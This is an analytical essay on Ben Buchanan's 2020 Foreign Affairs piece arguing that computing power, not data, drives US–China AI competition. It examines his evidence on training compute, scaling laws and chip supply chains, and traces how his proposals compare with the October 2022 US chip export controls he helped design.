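# Ben Buchanan's 2020 essay "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong"

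## The essay and the belief it challenged

*The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* is an August 2020 essay in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* by Ben Buchanan, an American scholar of cybersecurity and statecraft. Buchanan argued that American policymakers concerned with artificial intelligence focused on data and algorithms and neglected computing power, where the United States and its allies led China. He wanted them to preserve and use that lead, partly through export controls (government restrictions on sales abroad) on chips and chipmaking equipment.

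The essay was out by 10 August, the date on a Greek repost, inewsgr's *The U.S. has AI competition all wrong* (2020). Buchanan's employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET), announced it in a newsletter around the middle of the month. It is well under 2,000 words and presents no original research. It is worth rereading mainly because its proposals can be compared with a policy Buchanan later helped make, which is rare for a magazine essay. He went on to work in the White House, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, drawing on reporting by WIRED, counts him among the people behind the October 2022 controls on chip exports to China.

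Before the essay, Buchanan had worked mostly on hacking between states. He took a doctorate in War Studies at King's College London and wrote two books on cyber operations, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) and *The Hacker and the State* (2020), according to CSET's *Ben Buchanan*. When the essay appeared, he taught at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service and directed the CyberAI Project at CSET, according to MIT Technology Review's *Ben Buchanan* page. Georgetown had set up CSET in January 2019 to study the security effects of emerging technologies, according to Daniels and Chang's *National Power After AI* (2021). Buchanan thus came to the subject of chips from studying how states gain advantages over one another, which shows in his description of advanced computing as "a powerful point of leverage between nations".

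### Training, compute and the AI triad

The essay's basic vocabulary also appears in a longer paper Buchanan published the same month, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. The paper summarizes modern AI in 13 words: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Buchanan called the three inputs in that sentence (data, algorithms and computing power) the AI triad, his own name for a division that, as he acknowledged, computer scientists had long used.

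In machine learning, a program works out its own rules from examples. In the older approach, expert systems, people wrote down their knowledge in a form a computer could process. Buchanan's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and drew heavily on knowledge grandmasters had supplied in advance. A machine-learning model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with no such knowledge built in. Training adjusts those numbers to fit data.

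Buchanan illustrates this in the CSET paper with GPT-3, a text generator that the research lab OpenAI built. For the data, engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of human writing. The algorithm consisted of the network's design and its learning procedure. The network had around 175 billion parameters and one task, predicting the next word of a passage. In training, the model predicted a word, the procedure compared the prediction with the word that actually followed, and every parameter shifted slightly in the direction that would have made the right word more likely. The process repeated with passage after passage for days on high-performance computers. Each correction took an enormous amount of arithmetic, which required the third input, compute. This is the industry's word for the computing power used to train or run an AI system, measured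 in calculations performed.

The paper and the essay share this framework but serve different purposes. Buchanan wrote the paper as a primer. He worried that officials who did not understand AI would become "a passive audience" to the engineers and would miss what the technology could not yet do, so he explained each input in turn and then asked what it meant for policy. He also discussed flaws of machine learning, such as hidden bias and a lack of transparency, which he left out of the essay. He wrote the essay as advocacy, arguing that Washington had undervalued one of the three inputs and recommending ways to respond.

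### Data as the new oil

Much of the American debate in those years started from data. Schneier on Security's *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race* (2019) described a conventional story among foreign-policy experts and the defence establishment that China would end up with the more powerful AI because it would have more data. In this account, AI systems improve as they learn from more data, and useful data is scarce because somebody has to gather it from real people doing real things. China has about four times the population of the United States, and its government collects information on citizens with few of the privacy limits that Western countries impose on themselves.

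Kai-Fu Lee gave the story its best-known image when he wrote in *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018, that if data is the new oil, China is the new Saudi Arabia. Lee had run Google's business in China and by then headed Sinovation Ventures, a venture-capital firm in Beijing. He repeated the comparison at a forum in Beijing that month, where he ranked data as the most significant of China's advantages in AI, as Gao and Wu reported in *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (2018). In *Data Sheet*, a Fortune newsletter, Pressman and Chandler (2018) summarised the book as a prediction that China would take over global leadership in AI within a decade. Lee gave a shorter forecast for business AI in a talk at New York University, where he thought China could pass the United States in as little as two years, according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war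 against the US*.

Lee argued that China had more data per person as well as more people. In an interview excerpted by the blog Writer Interviews (2018), the broadcaster Fareed Zakaria suggested that China would have more data because it had four times as many people. Lee replied that the gap was wider than that, because Chinese users used their phones far more than Americans did to pay for things, hire bicycles and order meals, and each of these acts left a record that a company could learn from. He added that Chinese entrepreneurs were quicker to try out new algorithms on the data.

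The oil comparison soon reached American electoral politics, though with some confusion about its purpose. On 1 November 2019 Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, asked a crowd in Iowa to name the oil of the twenty-first century, and the crowd shouted "data". In his *Remarks at the Iowa Democratic Party Liberty and Justice Celebration* (2019), Yang argued that technology companies owed Americans something similar to the dividend Alaska pays its residents from oil. The speech did not concern China. Three weeks later, in a televised debate, he again called data the new oil while proposing a "world data organization" modelled on the World Trade Organization, as the transcript in Euronews' *Read Democratic debate transcript November 20 2019* (2019) shows. He also warned that the United States might be losing an AI arms race because China had access to more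 data and Beijing was subsidising the technology with billions of dollars, according to VentureBeat's *Buttigieg and Yang say AI is essential to U.S. national security*. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) the following month agreed with Yang about China's strengths but objected to the talk of an arms race.

The belief was reasonable for the AI products of the time. A recommendation system learns from what people have clicked on, watched or bought, and the company running the service holds those records. A lender's model learns from who repaid their loans. Face recognition needs many pictures of the same people in different light and from different angles, and a state that puts cameras in its streets can collect them on a scale that would cause an uproar elsewhere. Commercial services also benefit from a feedback loop in which more users produce more examples, more examples improve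 the product, and a better product attracts more users. Chinese and American companies could both buy chips, so chips did little to explain who would win, and it was natural to look for the difference in data, which the companies kept to themselves.

Some writers went further and ranked computing power below the other inputs. *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, an essay in The National Interest, stated that "in AI, brainpower matters more than computing power." Harvard's Belfer Center also published a version by the political scientist Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had asked for advice on these questions, so this was not a fringe opinion. The essay supported its claim by counting graduates, with 185,000 computer scientists a year in China against 65,000 in the United States,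 and 1.3 million graduates in science and engineering fields against 300,000. These figures suggest that China had no shortage of talent, but they are not evidence that talent matters more than chips. The essay also held that a large quantity of good data was the decisive advantage in applying AI, as opposed to inventing it, and it put China ahead there too.

### Two ways of answering it

The oil comparison had critics well before August 2020. Alec Stapp (2019), in *Why Data Is Not the New Oil*, called it the dumbest meme in technology policy and listed seven things wrong with it. The first is that data, unlike oil, is not rivalrous. Any number of companies can train models on copies of the same file, whereas a barrel of oil can be burned only once. This is correct as economics, but it only slightly weakens Lee's case, because a Chinese payments company has no reason to share its records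 with an American rival, even though it could do so without losing them.

A more serious critique came from Buchanan's colleagues Husanjot Chahal, Ryan Fedasiuk and Carrick Flynn in *Messier than Oil*, a paper on data and military AI that CSET announced shortly before his essay. They quoted Lee's line about Saudi Arabia in their opening paragraph, then asked what a "data advantage" would involve. They argued that raw volume is a poor measure of it, because data helps only once somebody has stored it digitally, cleaned it, labelled it and put it into a form that can train an algorithm for a particular purpose. The country that does this first has an advantage for that purpose, whatever the total size of its archives. A small collection of carefully labelled sonar recordings would help a submarine-detection system more than any number of restaurant orders.

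The same example illustrates their other main finding, that commercial data transfers badly to military uses. The Chinese government can requisition data from private companies in ways the American government cannot, which was a large part of what alarmed people in Washington. But the data a weapon needs depends on where it will operate. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the paper by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of a self-driving tank on ground broken up by shellfire, which would learn nothing useful from the traffic data of civilian self-driving cars. Chahal and colleagues also thought that newer techniques, such as learning from a handful of examples or training on artificial data, might make large real-world collections less important, though it was unclear how well these techniques would suit military needs.

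Much of Lee's argument still holds for business, which was his main subject. A finding about tanks does not make Chinese payment records any less useful to a Chinese payments company. The finding does weaken the argument common in Washington, which moved from China's shopping and payment data to its military power with little reasoning to connect the two.

Buchanan cautioned against overstating China's advantage in data, but he granted that China did well in both data and algorithms, since its bureaucracy gathered information on a huge scale and its technology firms had made real progress in research. He objected that the comparison left out another input. Chahal and colleagues doubted that having more raw data was an advantage at all, whereas Buchanan could accept the advantage and still deny that it decided the contest.

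Buchanan's argument has the advantage of holding even if Lee was right about data. But because he concedes two of the three inputs, or at least doesn't contest them, his whole case depends on the third, compute. Compute must be a real limit on progress in AI, and it must be something China can't readily buy or build. If either condition fails, his concessions leave the United States looking weaker than it did before he made them.

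Buchanan is less careful with his opponents than with China. The essay never mentions Lee or anyone else who held the view it attacks. It refers only to a "trope" found in marketing material and presidential primaries, which it introduces with the phrase "the sole input to modern AI". Hardly anyone prominent believed that data was the *sole* input. Lee also gave credit to entrepreneurs, Yang to subsidies, and Allison and Schmidt to talent. Buchanan neither describes nor answers the mechanism behind the data argument, which is that people leave records behind when they use their phones for much of daily life.

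Buchanan's complaint that policymakers neglected compute is also somewhat too broad. The same CSET newsletter that announced the essay reported that the Commerce Department had just further restricted the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei's access to chips made with American equipment. Officials clearly knew that chips could serve as leverage, and they were using that leverage against Huawei. Buchanan thought they had not made the connection to AI.

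The essay's subtitle, "Computing Power, Not Data, Is the Secret to Tech Dominance", is stronger than the text beneath it, and magazine editors often write these lines. In his last paragraph, Buchanan calls data and algorithms "critical" and adds that they mean little without the compute to back them up. He is claiming that compute is necessary, not that data is unimportant. If an AI system needs all three inputs, no single one is the secret. On this more modest reading, a contest between two countries is decided by which input one of them has trouble getting. Buchanan thought that for China this input was advanced chips.

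## How the argument runs from computing power to national advantage

Buchanan's case for chips rests on four claims, though the essay, which the magazine Majalla also ran in full, never lists them:

1. Progress in AI needs fast-growing amounts of compute.
2. Compute on that scale is expensive and hard to produce.
3. The United States and its allies control its production.
4. They can use that control against China.

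Each claim depends on the one before it. Buchanan uses most of his figures to support the first three. He gives a single example for the fourth, which is the claim a policymaker would act on.

### The growth of training compute

Buchanan's main figure is that the compute used to train top AI projects rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. He took it from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which put the doubling time at 3.4 months. If phone batteries had improved at the same rate, he writes, one that lasted a day in 2012 would have lasted more than 800 years by 2018.

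A 300,000-fold rise is about 18 doublings. Ordinary progress in chips would have brought only about three in six years. Under Moore's law, the observation that the power of leading chips doubles about every two years, that is a factor of 8 (OpenAI gives 7, for a period slightly shorter than six years). This leaves a factor of more than 37,000 that better basic chips don't explain.

Buchanan names two further causes, parallelization (dividing a training run among many chips that work at the same time) and specialised chips. Hwang (2018) explains in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that most machine learning runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for computer graphics. A GPU spreads a calculation across many small processors, which also suits neural networks. More specialised chips are faster still but can do fewer kinds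 of work.

Spending also helped cause the growth in compute. Buchanan treats it as a consequence, but OpenAI counted researchers' willingness to pay among the main causes. The calculations behind the chart in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* show why. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, trained on two GPUs for five or six days. A later experiment called Neural Architecture Search, which trained 12,800 networks in search of a good design, used 800 GPUs for 28 days. Total compute rose by a factor of about 5,300. The later project had 400 times as many chips and ran them five times as long, but each chip was only 2.7 times as fast. Nearly all of the increase came from using more hardware for longer, which costs more.

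A lab at the frontier needs advanced chips in bulk, and a government can spot and stop bulk purchases more easily than a few boxes of samples, which supports Buchanan's argument. But if the number of chips matters more than their quality, a determined state could also make up for worse chips by using more of them. That would weaken the argument, and Buchanan does not discuss it.

The trend also covers only well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time. OpenAI separately listed important results that had used very little. One of these was the Transformer, a network design published in 2017. Its training took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day. GPT-3, which uses the same basic design, took about 41,000 times as much. An important idea could therefore be developed with little compute, even though exploiting it took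 far more. So when Buchanan writes that without fast processors "progress in AI grinds to a halt", he is right about building ever-larger systems but overstates the case for research as a whole. CSET also later called the 3.4-month doubling unsustainable because of cost, the supply of hardware and engineering difficulties.

### GPT-3 and the scaling laws

For GPT-3, Buchanan gives a training total of 3,640 petaflop/s-days. At 8.64 × 10^19 calculations each, that makes about 3.14 × 10^23 calculations. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, show where the number comes from. The model processed 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter took part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters took about twice as much arithmetic again, which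 brings the count to six calculations per parameter per token:

6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10^23

The two totals agree to within rounding.

Buchanan is less careful about training data, and overstates the amount of text used to train GPT-3 by a factor of between four and five. His figure of "almost a trillion words of human writing" describes Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, before OpenAI filtered it. The model processed 300 billion tokens during training, which is roughly 210 billion words at the ratio of tokens to words in a similar collection of web text.

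The correct figures would have supported Buchanan's argument better. For this model, at least, compute was scarcer than data. OpenAI used only 44 percent of its filtered Common Crawl text during training. When its engineers found that a bug had let some test material into the training data, they didn't retrain the model because it would have cost too much.

Buchanan also left out the paper that best supported him. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had published their results in January, seven months before the essay. They trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. For each model they measured the loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token. Loss fell along smooth curves as models, datasets and compute grew. For compute, the relationship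 was

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the training compute when the lab divides it in the best way between model size and data, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the measurements. The small exponent means that progress is slow. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3 percent, and halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times the compute. Model size and data show similar diminishing returns, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, with a gain of only a few percent for each doubling.

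The low return supports Buchanan's argument, because a lab that wants steady improvement by this route must keep multiplying its compute. Since the curve is predictable, the lab can judge in advance whether the chips are worth buying. Kaplan and colleagues also thought that data requirements would grow slowly. By their formulas, a lab with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data, though later research revised this split in favour of data. But they also made clear that model size, data and compute must grow together, because a lab that enlarges its model without adding data soon gains very little.

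In a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan called this paper "probably the strongest technical signal" of the importance of compute. He also acknowledged that he could not prove his hypotheses to anyone when he entered the White House in 2021. That acknowledgment fairly describes the evidence in 2020. Brown and colleagues had extended the curve by another factor of 100 and found that GPT-3 stayed close to it, with better results on trivia, translation and many other tasks. But nobody had shown that better text prediction would give a country military or economic power, and the essay doesn't show it either when it moves from a program that writes stories to a contest between states.

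Some military systems may not need much compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is a good lever for policy, but identifies specialised military AI as a danger that controls on large-scale compute would probably miss. A submarine-detection system trained on a small set of sonar recordings would be one example.

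### Expensive factories and a few suppliers

Buchanan cites what he calls Moore's lesser-known second law, that the price of a chip factory doubles every four years. He writes that new factories cost more than $20 billion and that some of the machines inside cost more than $100 million each. Costs have kept rising. The policy institute CEPA reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has kept its capital spending near the top of a $52 billion to $56 billion range and still warns of tight capacity.

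High cost matters because it drives companies out of the chip business. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) counted 94 chipmakers, including 19 from China, that could produce, or planned to produce, chips at the standard of 1999. For the standard of 2020 they counted three, none from China: TSMC, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. High cost alone does not favour the United States, because American labs also pay for chips and, according to the same paper, the Chinese government planned to spend $150 billion on its chip industry over ten years.

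Khan and Flynn also consider whether China could simply use more of its older chips. They compared the cost of making a chip with a fixed number of transistors and running it for three years, at different transistor sizes. Older technology was slower and cost much more. That gives a company a strong reason to buy new chips, but a state with strategic motives might accept the higher cost.

By 2020 the suppliers were in a handful of countries. Buchanan writes that American companies dominated chip design software and that the United States, South Korea and Taiwan had the leading factories. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States held more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. Khan and Flynn give the same share and put China's at about 2 percent. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company,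 makes them.

China, by contrast, imported 84 percent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of the rest, so Chinese firms supplied only about 8 percent of the chips the country used. CSIS's *China's Pursuit of Semiconductor Independence* gives matching figures, and the Hoover Institution put the share at about 6.6 percent for 2021. These numbers cover all chips, including many unrelated to AI. Khan and Flynn's figures for factories are more relevant. They put Chinese firms' share of the world's chipmaking capacity at 15.2 percent, but at only 3 percent when they gave more weight to advanced production.

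Buchanan uses history to argue that China will find this gap hard to close. In 1977 Chinese planners decided to build a chip industry and expected it to compete internationally within several years. The effort failed because of technical barriers, a shortage of experienced engineers and poor central planning, and by the 1990s the government had largely lost interest. In 2014 a dozen leading engineers urged the government to try again, and it set up the National Integrated Circuit Fund, known as the "big fund", with the aim of meeting 80 percent of China's demand for chips by 2030.

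Two failed or lagging attempts do not prove that a third will fail. The CSIS study attributes the earlier results mainly to Chinese firms' lack of experience and know-how, and less to limited access to equipment. If so, the American lead is more secure than the equipment figures suggest, because decades of experience can't be shipped like machines. But firms can hire experienced engineers, and controls on machines don't prevent that. Khan and Flynn report that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, got as far as it did partly by hiring perhaps a thousand engineers from Taiwan's chip industry.

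Buchanan's phrase "the United States and its allies" also obscures the fact that Washington does not own ASML or TSMC and has to persuade or pressure the governments that can restrict them. His one example shows that persuasion could work: in 2018, the Trump administration successfully pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of a $150 million machine to China. But Khan and Flynn note that the relevant countries already had export controls on much of the equipment used to print circuits and usually granted the licences anyway.

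A country that makes chips also doesn't necessarily have much computing power. South Korea has some of the world's leading chip factories, but the Carnegie Endowment found in 2026 that the country had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

### The proposals and their caveats

Buchanan asks policymakers to consider restricting exports of certain processors or of chipmaking equipment. He also wants more money for research and development, and support for Western chip industries to avoid a repeat of what happened in telecommunications equipment, where the United States lost much of the market to Huawei and others. He wants academic researchers to have access to compute, since few if any could have afforded to train GPT-3. An addendum to OpenAI's 2018 analysis similarly suggested more funding for academic AI research. The essay does not specify which chips to restrict,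 how much to spend or which legal powers to use.

The export proposal aims both to slow China's AI development and to "ensure its reliance on existing producers". These aims conflict because if Chinese companies cannot buy foreign chips, they will buy Chinese ones, however poor, and their money will help Chinese chipmakers improve.

To get around this, Khan and Flynn had already proposed that democracies refuse to sell China the machines for making advanced chips but keep selling it the chips, except to the military and the surveillance apparatus. Chinese factories would then lack both good equipment and a captive market. Khan and Flynn estimated that China's quality-adjusted share of world capacity would fall from 3 percent to 0.2 percent. The plan would work slowly, because factories could keep using their imported machines until they wore out. Meanwhile, commercial AI labs in China could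 train on the best foreign chips. Buchanan mentions controls on chips and on equipment almost as alternatives, without explaining that they serve different purposes. The October 2022 controls covered both.

Buchanan concedes that controls may have diminishing returns and that, without Western competition, China might build up its own industry in the long run. He thinks restricting equipment may be the most promising option because China is less likely to develop it alone. China's spending supports his view. Khan and Flynn report that, of the first $12.7 billion that one state fund had spent by 2017, 65 percent went to chip factories and only 8 percent to equipment and materials. But CSET found that China gained market share in six segments of the equipment market between 2019 and 2024.

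It is harder to say how much of such progress the controls caused. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* argues that China set out to end its dependence on foreign equipment long before the United States expanded its controls, and Buchanan's own history of Chinese plans supports this. Still, controls give Chinese toolmakers customers that government ambition alone does not, because factories that would rather buy equipment abroad have to buy it at home.

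Buchanan adds that the window for action is probably closing, but he does not explain why. Khan and Flynn argue that Chinese chip factories could catch up with enough subsidies and imported equipment, because they were only about three generations behind and progress in the most advanced chipmaking was slowing as transistors became harder to shrink.

### Why necessity is not enough

Since AI needs data and algorithms as well as compute, the need for compute is not enough reason to single it out. The argument also requires that compute be scarce and come from a few suppliers who can refuse to sell it. Sastry and colleagues state this premise directly, using Buchanan's triad. Once a dataset or research paper is public, anyone can copy it, and a government cannot recall the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.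 A chip, however, is a physical object with limited capacity, and whoever holds it can keep others from using it. Sastry and colleagues therefore rate the ease of excluding others as high for compute, medium for data and low for algorithms.

GPT-3 illustrates the difference. A Chinese lab could read the Transformer paper and download Common Crawl, just as OpenAI had, but it had no such access to the cluster of advanced GPUs that Microsoft had provided for the training. Chinese companies could keep their payment records from American rivals, but OpenAI had not needed such records to build GPT-3.

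Buchanan supplies most of this premise, though he never states the contrast with data and algorithms. His figures on factories and equipment show scarcity and concentration, and his Dutch example shows a supplier's government blocking a sale. Hwang had already argued in 2018 that the supply chain for computing power gave governments a way to influence AI, and had complained that writers on AI mentioned computing power only as a cause of recent breakthroughs. Buchanan turned Hwang's general observation into a strategy against one country.

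A ban on chip sales does not necessarily cut off the use of computing power, because a company can rent it from a cloud provider without importing chips. Withholding chips makes it harder for a rival to train a frontier model, but it does not stop the rival from obtaining one that somebody else has trained. A trained model is a file, and Sastry and colleagues point out that if its developer publishes it or a spy steals it, others can run copies with relatively little compute.

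Even with these gaps, the essay makes a reasonable case that compute gave the United States and its allies leverage. The leverage depended on China needing advanced chips, having no other source for some years, and facing suppliers willing to refuse to sell them. The subtitle makes a much stronger claim, that computing power is "the secret to tech dominance". That claim holds only if the country with the most compute also comes out ahead in using AI, and Buchanan offers no evidence that it will. He did not defend that assumption in the ChinaTalk interview, where he said that a lead in compute "buys us time" and that the United States could build the best models and still fall behind, as Britain and France did after inventing the tank.

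## Reception and the path to the 2022 chip export controls

The essay attracted little public attention in 2020. A few outlets, including Majalla, reprinted it, but it seems to have drawn no published reply in the months after it appeared.

Two months later James Ryseff, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, took nearly the opposite view in *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* (2020). He wrote that American technologists had until then relied on elite researchers and faster computers to outperform Chinese rivals, and that data now mattered more. He questioned only whether China was ahead in data. He pointed out that Google and Facebook collected data from users across most of the world, while Baidu and WeChat had few users outside China. For the military, he wanted NATO members to make their data compatible, since the US Army could not easily combine data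 from its own tanks with data from Marine Corps tanks, let alone British ones.

Ryseff does not mention Buchanan, so his article is not a rebuttal. But he cites a report on data quality from CSET, Buchanan's own centre, and still regards computing power as a past advantage.

### Earlier and parallel work

Hwang had argued in general terms in 2018 that chips were a source of leverage, and Khan and Flynn had worked out a much more detailed plan before Buchanan's essay appeared. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that "many of us had written about this in 2019 and 2020". His essay was a short public version of an argument that a small group already shared.

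The National Security Commission on AI was pursuing similar ideas. Chris McGuire, who led research there, told The Wire China that its staff saw that the chip supply chain had a chokepoint and that the Trump administration had shown how to use it. In 2021 the commission recommended export controls on China in a 750-page report to Congress.

The Trump administration's example came from its campaign against Huawei, which it put on the Entity List in 2019. The list names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with American technology without a licence. The listing did much less damage than officials had promised. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS told The Wire China that suppliers argued that goods never shipped from the United States were not American exports.

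Huawei's phone processors show why that argument worked. By late 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7-nanometre processors, according to CSIS's *Chip Race China Gives Huawei Steering Wheel*, and both companies designed the chips themselves and paid TSMC to make them. A Huawei chip therefore went from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in China without entering the United States.

In 2020 the Commerce Department closed this gap with the foreign direct product rule. Ordinary export controls depend on where a good is shipped from or how much American content it contains, whereas this rule depends on the technology used to make it. A foreign factory that uses certain American machines, software or know-how to produce a chip needs a licence from Washington to send it to the customers or countries that the rule covers. TSMC's factories used American equipment, so TSMC needed permission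 to supply Huawei, although neither company is American.

The rule let the US government block a Taiwanese company's sale without the Taiwanese government's agreement, whereas Buchanan had attributed control over such sales to "the United States and its allies" jointly. His essay does not mention the rule, though the new restriction on Huawei that CSET's newsletter reported alongside the essay worked this way.

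The administration also put the chipmaker SMIC on the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales. Buchanan's date for the Dutch case is slightly wrong, because American pressure began in 2018 but the Dutch government did not let ASML's export licence lapse until 2019.

### How the Biden administration made the rule

By 2021 Buchanan had joined the Biden administration, as had McGuire and several colleagues from CSET, including Saif Khan, Tarun Chhabra and the centre's director, Jason Matheny. They took posts on the National Security Council staff and in the White House science office. According to The Wire China, they had instructions as early as the presidential transition to start working on controls for chipmaking equipment. They later extended the plan to AI chips and decided to use the foreign direct product rule, so that companies in other countries could not sell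 such chips to China either.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, "gave us a lot of rope" while the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine occupied most of the government. The work was still slow because several departments had to agree. In one meeting someone told him, "Professor Buchanan, you've worked out the theory", and added that the people in the room were dealing with practice. He now thinks the theory was the easier part, and that a decision to cut China off from such an important technology ought to be hard.

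By the end of 2021 the plan was firm enough to influence policy toward Russia. Two people told The Wire China that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party why the United States should not do the same to Russia if it was going to do this to China. The United States used the foreign direct product rule against Russia the following February, right after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

President Biden approved the China controls by early 2022. He asked his staff to keep them narrow, using images such as a scalpel, but told them to "go for the jugular" in competing with China generally. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands were going slowly. In August, China held large military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island.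 A former official said the exercises did not prompt the controls but made the work more urgent.

That month the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China. According to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, the news came out on 1 September and caused confusion because the licence requirement was only part of the plan. Sullivan explained the thinking in a speech on 16 September, saying that the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as chips but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Commerce Department published the full rule on 7 October.

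The rule covered a chip if its computing speed passed a threshold and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The link speed mattered because chips that share a training run have to exchange results constantly. Exporters needed a licence to send such chips to China, and officials would deny applications by default. The foreign direct product rule extended the requirement to chips made abroad.

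The rule also restricted exports of American equipment to Chinese factories that made advanced processors and memory, and required Americans to get a licence before helping those factories.

In public, the administration justified the controls on military grounds. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he and his colleagues had cited nuclear weapons and code-breaking before they considered very powerful AI, and that the policy made sense without it. His essay had a broader aim, to slow China's AI development as a whole. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, thinks this broader aim was the real one. He told The Wire China that the military rationale was "a nice lie" and that the controls were about ordinary business and consumer uses of AI. His claim goes too far as an account of everybody's motives, but the controls do stop sales to commercial buyers in China as well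 as to its army.

### The proposals beside the policy

| Subject | Buchanan's essay (2020) | What the US government did |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Consider restricting certain processors | Restricted the most powerful ones in October 2022, wherever companies made them |
| Chipmaking equipment | Restrict it, perhaps as the best option | Restricted American equipment in October 2022 and more foreign equipment in December 2024, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands |
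| Allies | Act with them | Acted first, then won Dutch and Japanese agreement in January 2023 |
| Domestic chip industry | Support it and fund research | Passed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, with about $52 billion for chips |
| Academic compute | Make it accessible to researchers | Opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 |

Buchanan had little influence on the policies in the last two rows. He told ChinaTalk that he gets "no credit" for the CHIPS Act, and credited Chhabra and Khan for their work on it. He described the act as a supply-chain policy that one could support without believing in powerful AI. The National AI Research Resource gives academics time on government and company computers, much as he had wanted. But members of Congress introduced bills for chip subsidies and for a task force to plan the research resource in June 2020, two months before his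 essay.

The policy differed from the essay mainly on equipment. Buchanan thought equipment controls might be the most promising option, and the White House group began with them. But in 2022 the government applied the foreign direct product rule to AI chips and not to chipmaking machines in general. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research lost business from advanced Chinese factories, while ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan could keep selling whatever their own governments allowed. The American companies complained, with some justification, that this put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals.

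The likely reason is that American companies design the leading AI chips, while much of the best chipmaking equipment comes from the Netherlands and Japan. TSMC had already complied with the Huawei rule, but the Dutch and Japanese governments were reluctant to restrict equipment, and the White House chose to persuade them. Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, called the decision to act first "a down payment" to show the allies that Washington would accept losses of its own. Both countries agreed to follow in January 2023, but then argued with Washington about which tools to cover and whether their engineers could still service machines in China. Their rules remained looser than the American ones.

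The policy on chips was harsher than some of its own designers had once advised. Khan and Flynn had wanted to keep selling advanced chips to commercial buyers in China. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that the complete halt to AI chip sales was one of the biggest surprises. Buchanan's essay was vague enough to be consistent with such a ban.

By the essay's reasoning, though, strict controls on chips and looser controls on equipment were an awkward combination. The chip controls gave Chinese chipmakers a captive market, and the equipment controls let them keep buying some of the foreign machines they needed to supply it.

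Buchanan later expressed regrets about the export controls. He told ChinaTalk that the more aggressive course would have been to use the foreign direct product rule to impose what amounted to a blanket ban on chipmaking equipment, instead of negotiating with the Dutch and the Japanese. He would also have acted sooner on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. The government did not restrict this memory until December 2024.

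Buchanan's other regret is that the 2022 rule covered only chips with fast links, which let Nvidia sell China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower links. In 2023 the government dropped the test for link speed and measured calculating power, both in total and relative to the chip's area, which he wishes it had done a year earlier. He also wanted more money for enforcement, a subject his essay never raised. He would change little else, except to do "even more, even faster".

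### How much credit the essay deserves

The essay anticipated the policy. Two years before the rule, Buchanan proposed restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment because of AI. He did not foresee the form the policy took, since he gave no performance thresholds and left out the legal tool that made the chip controls work abroad. Other people also anticipated the policy, and Khan and Flynn did so in more detail.

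There is also good evidence that Buchanan helped make the policy. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that he was in the group that designed it, and Buchanan describes the same group. But several former officials called Chhabra a key architect because he got the departments to cooperate. Most of this evidence comes from people who took part and are proud of the result, so it shows who was in the group more reliably than how much each member contributed.

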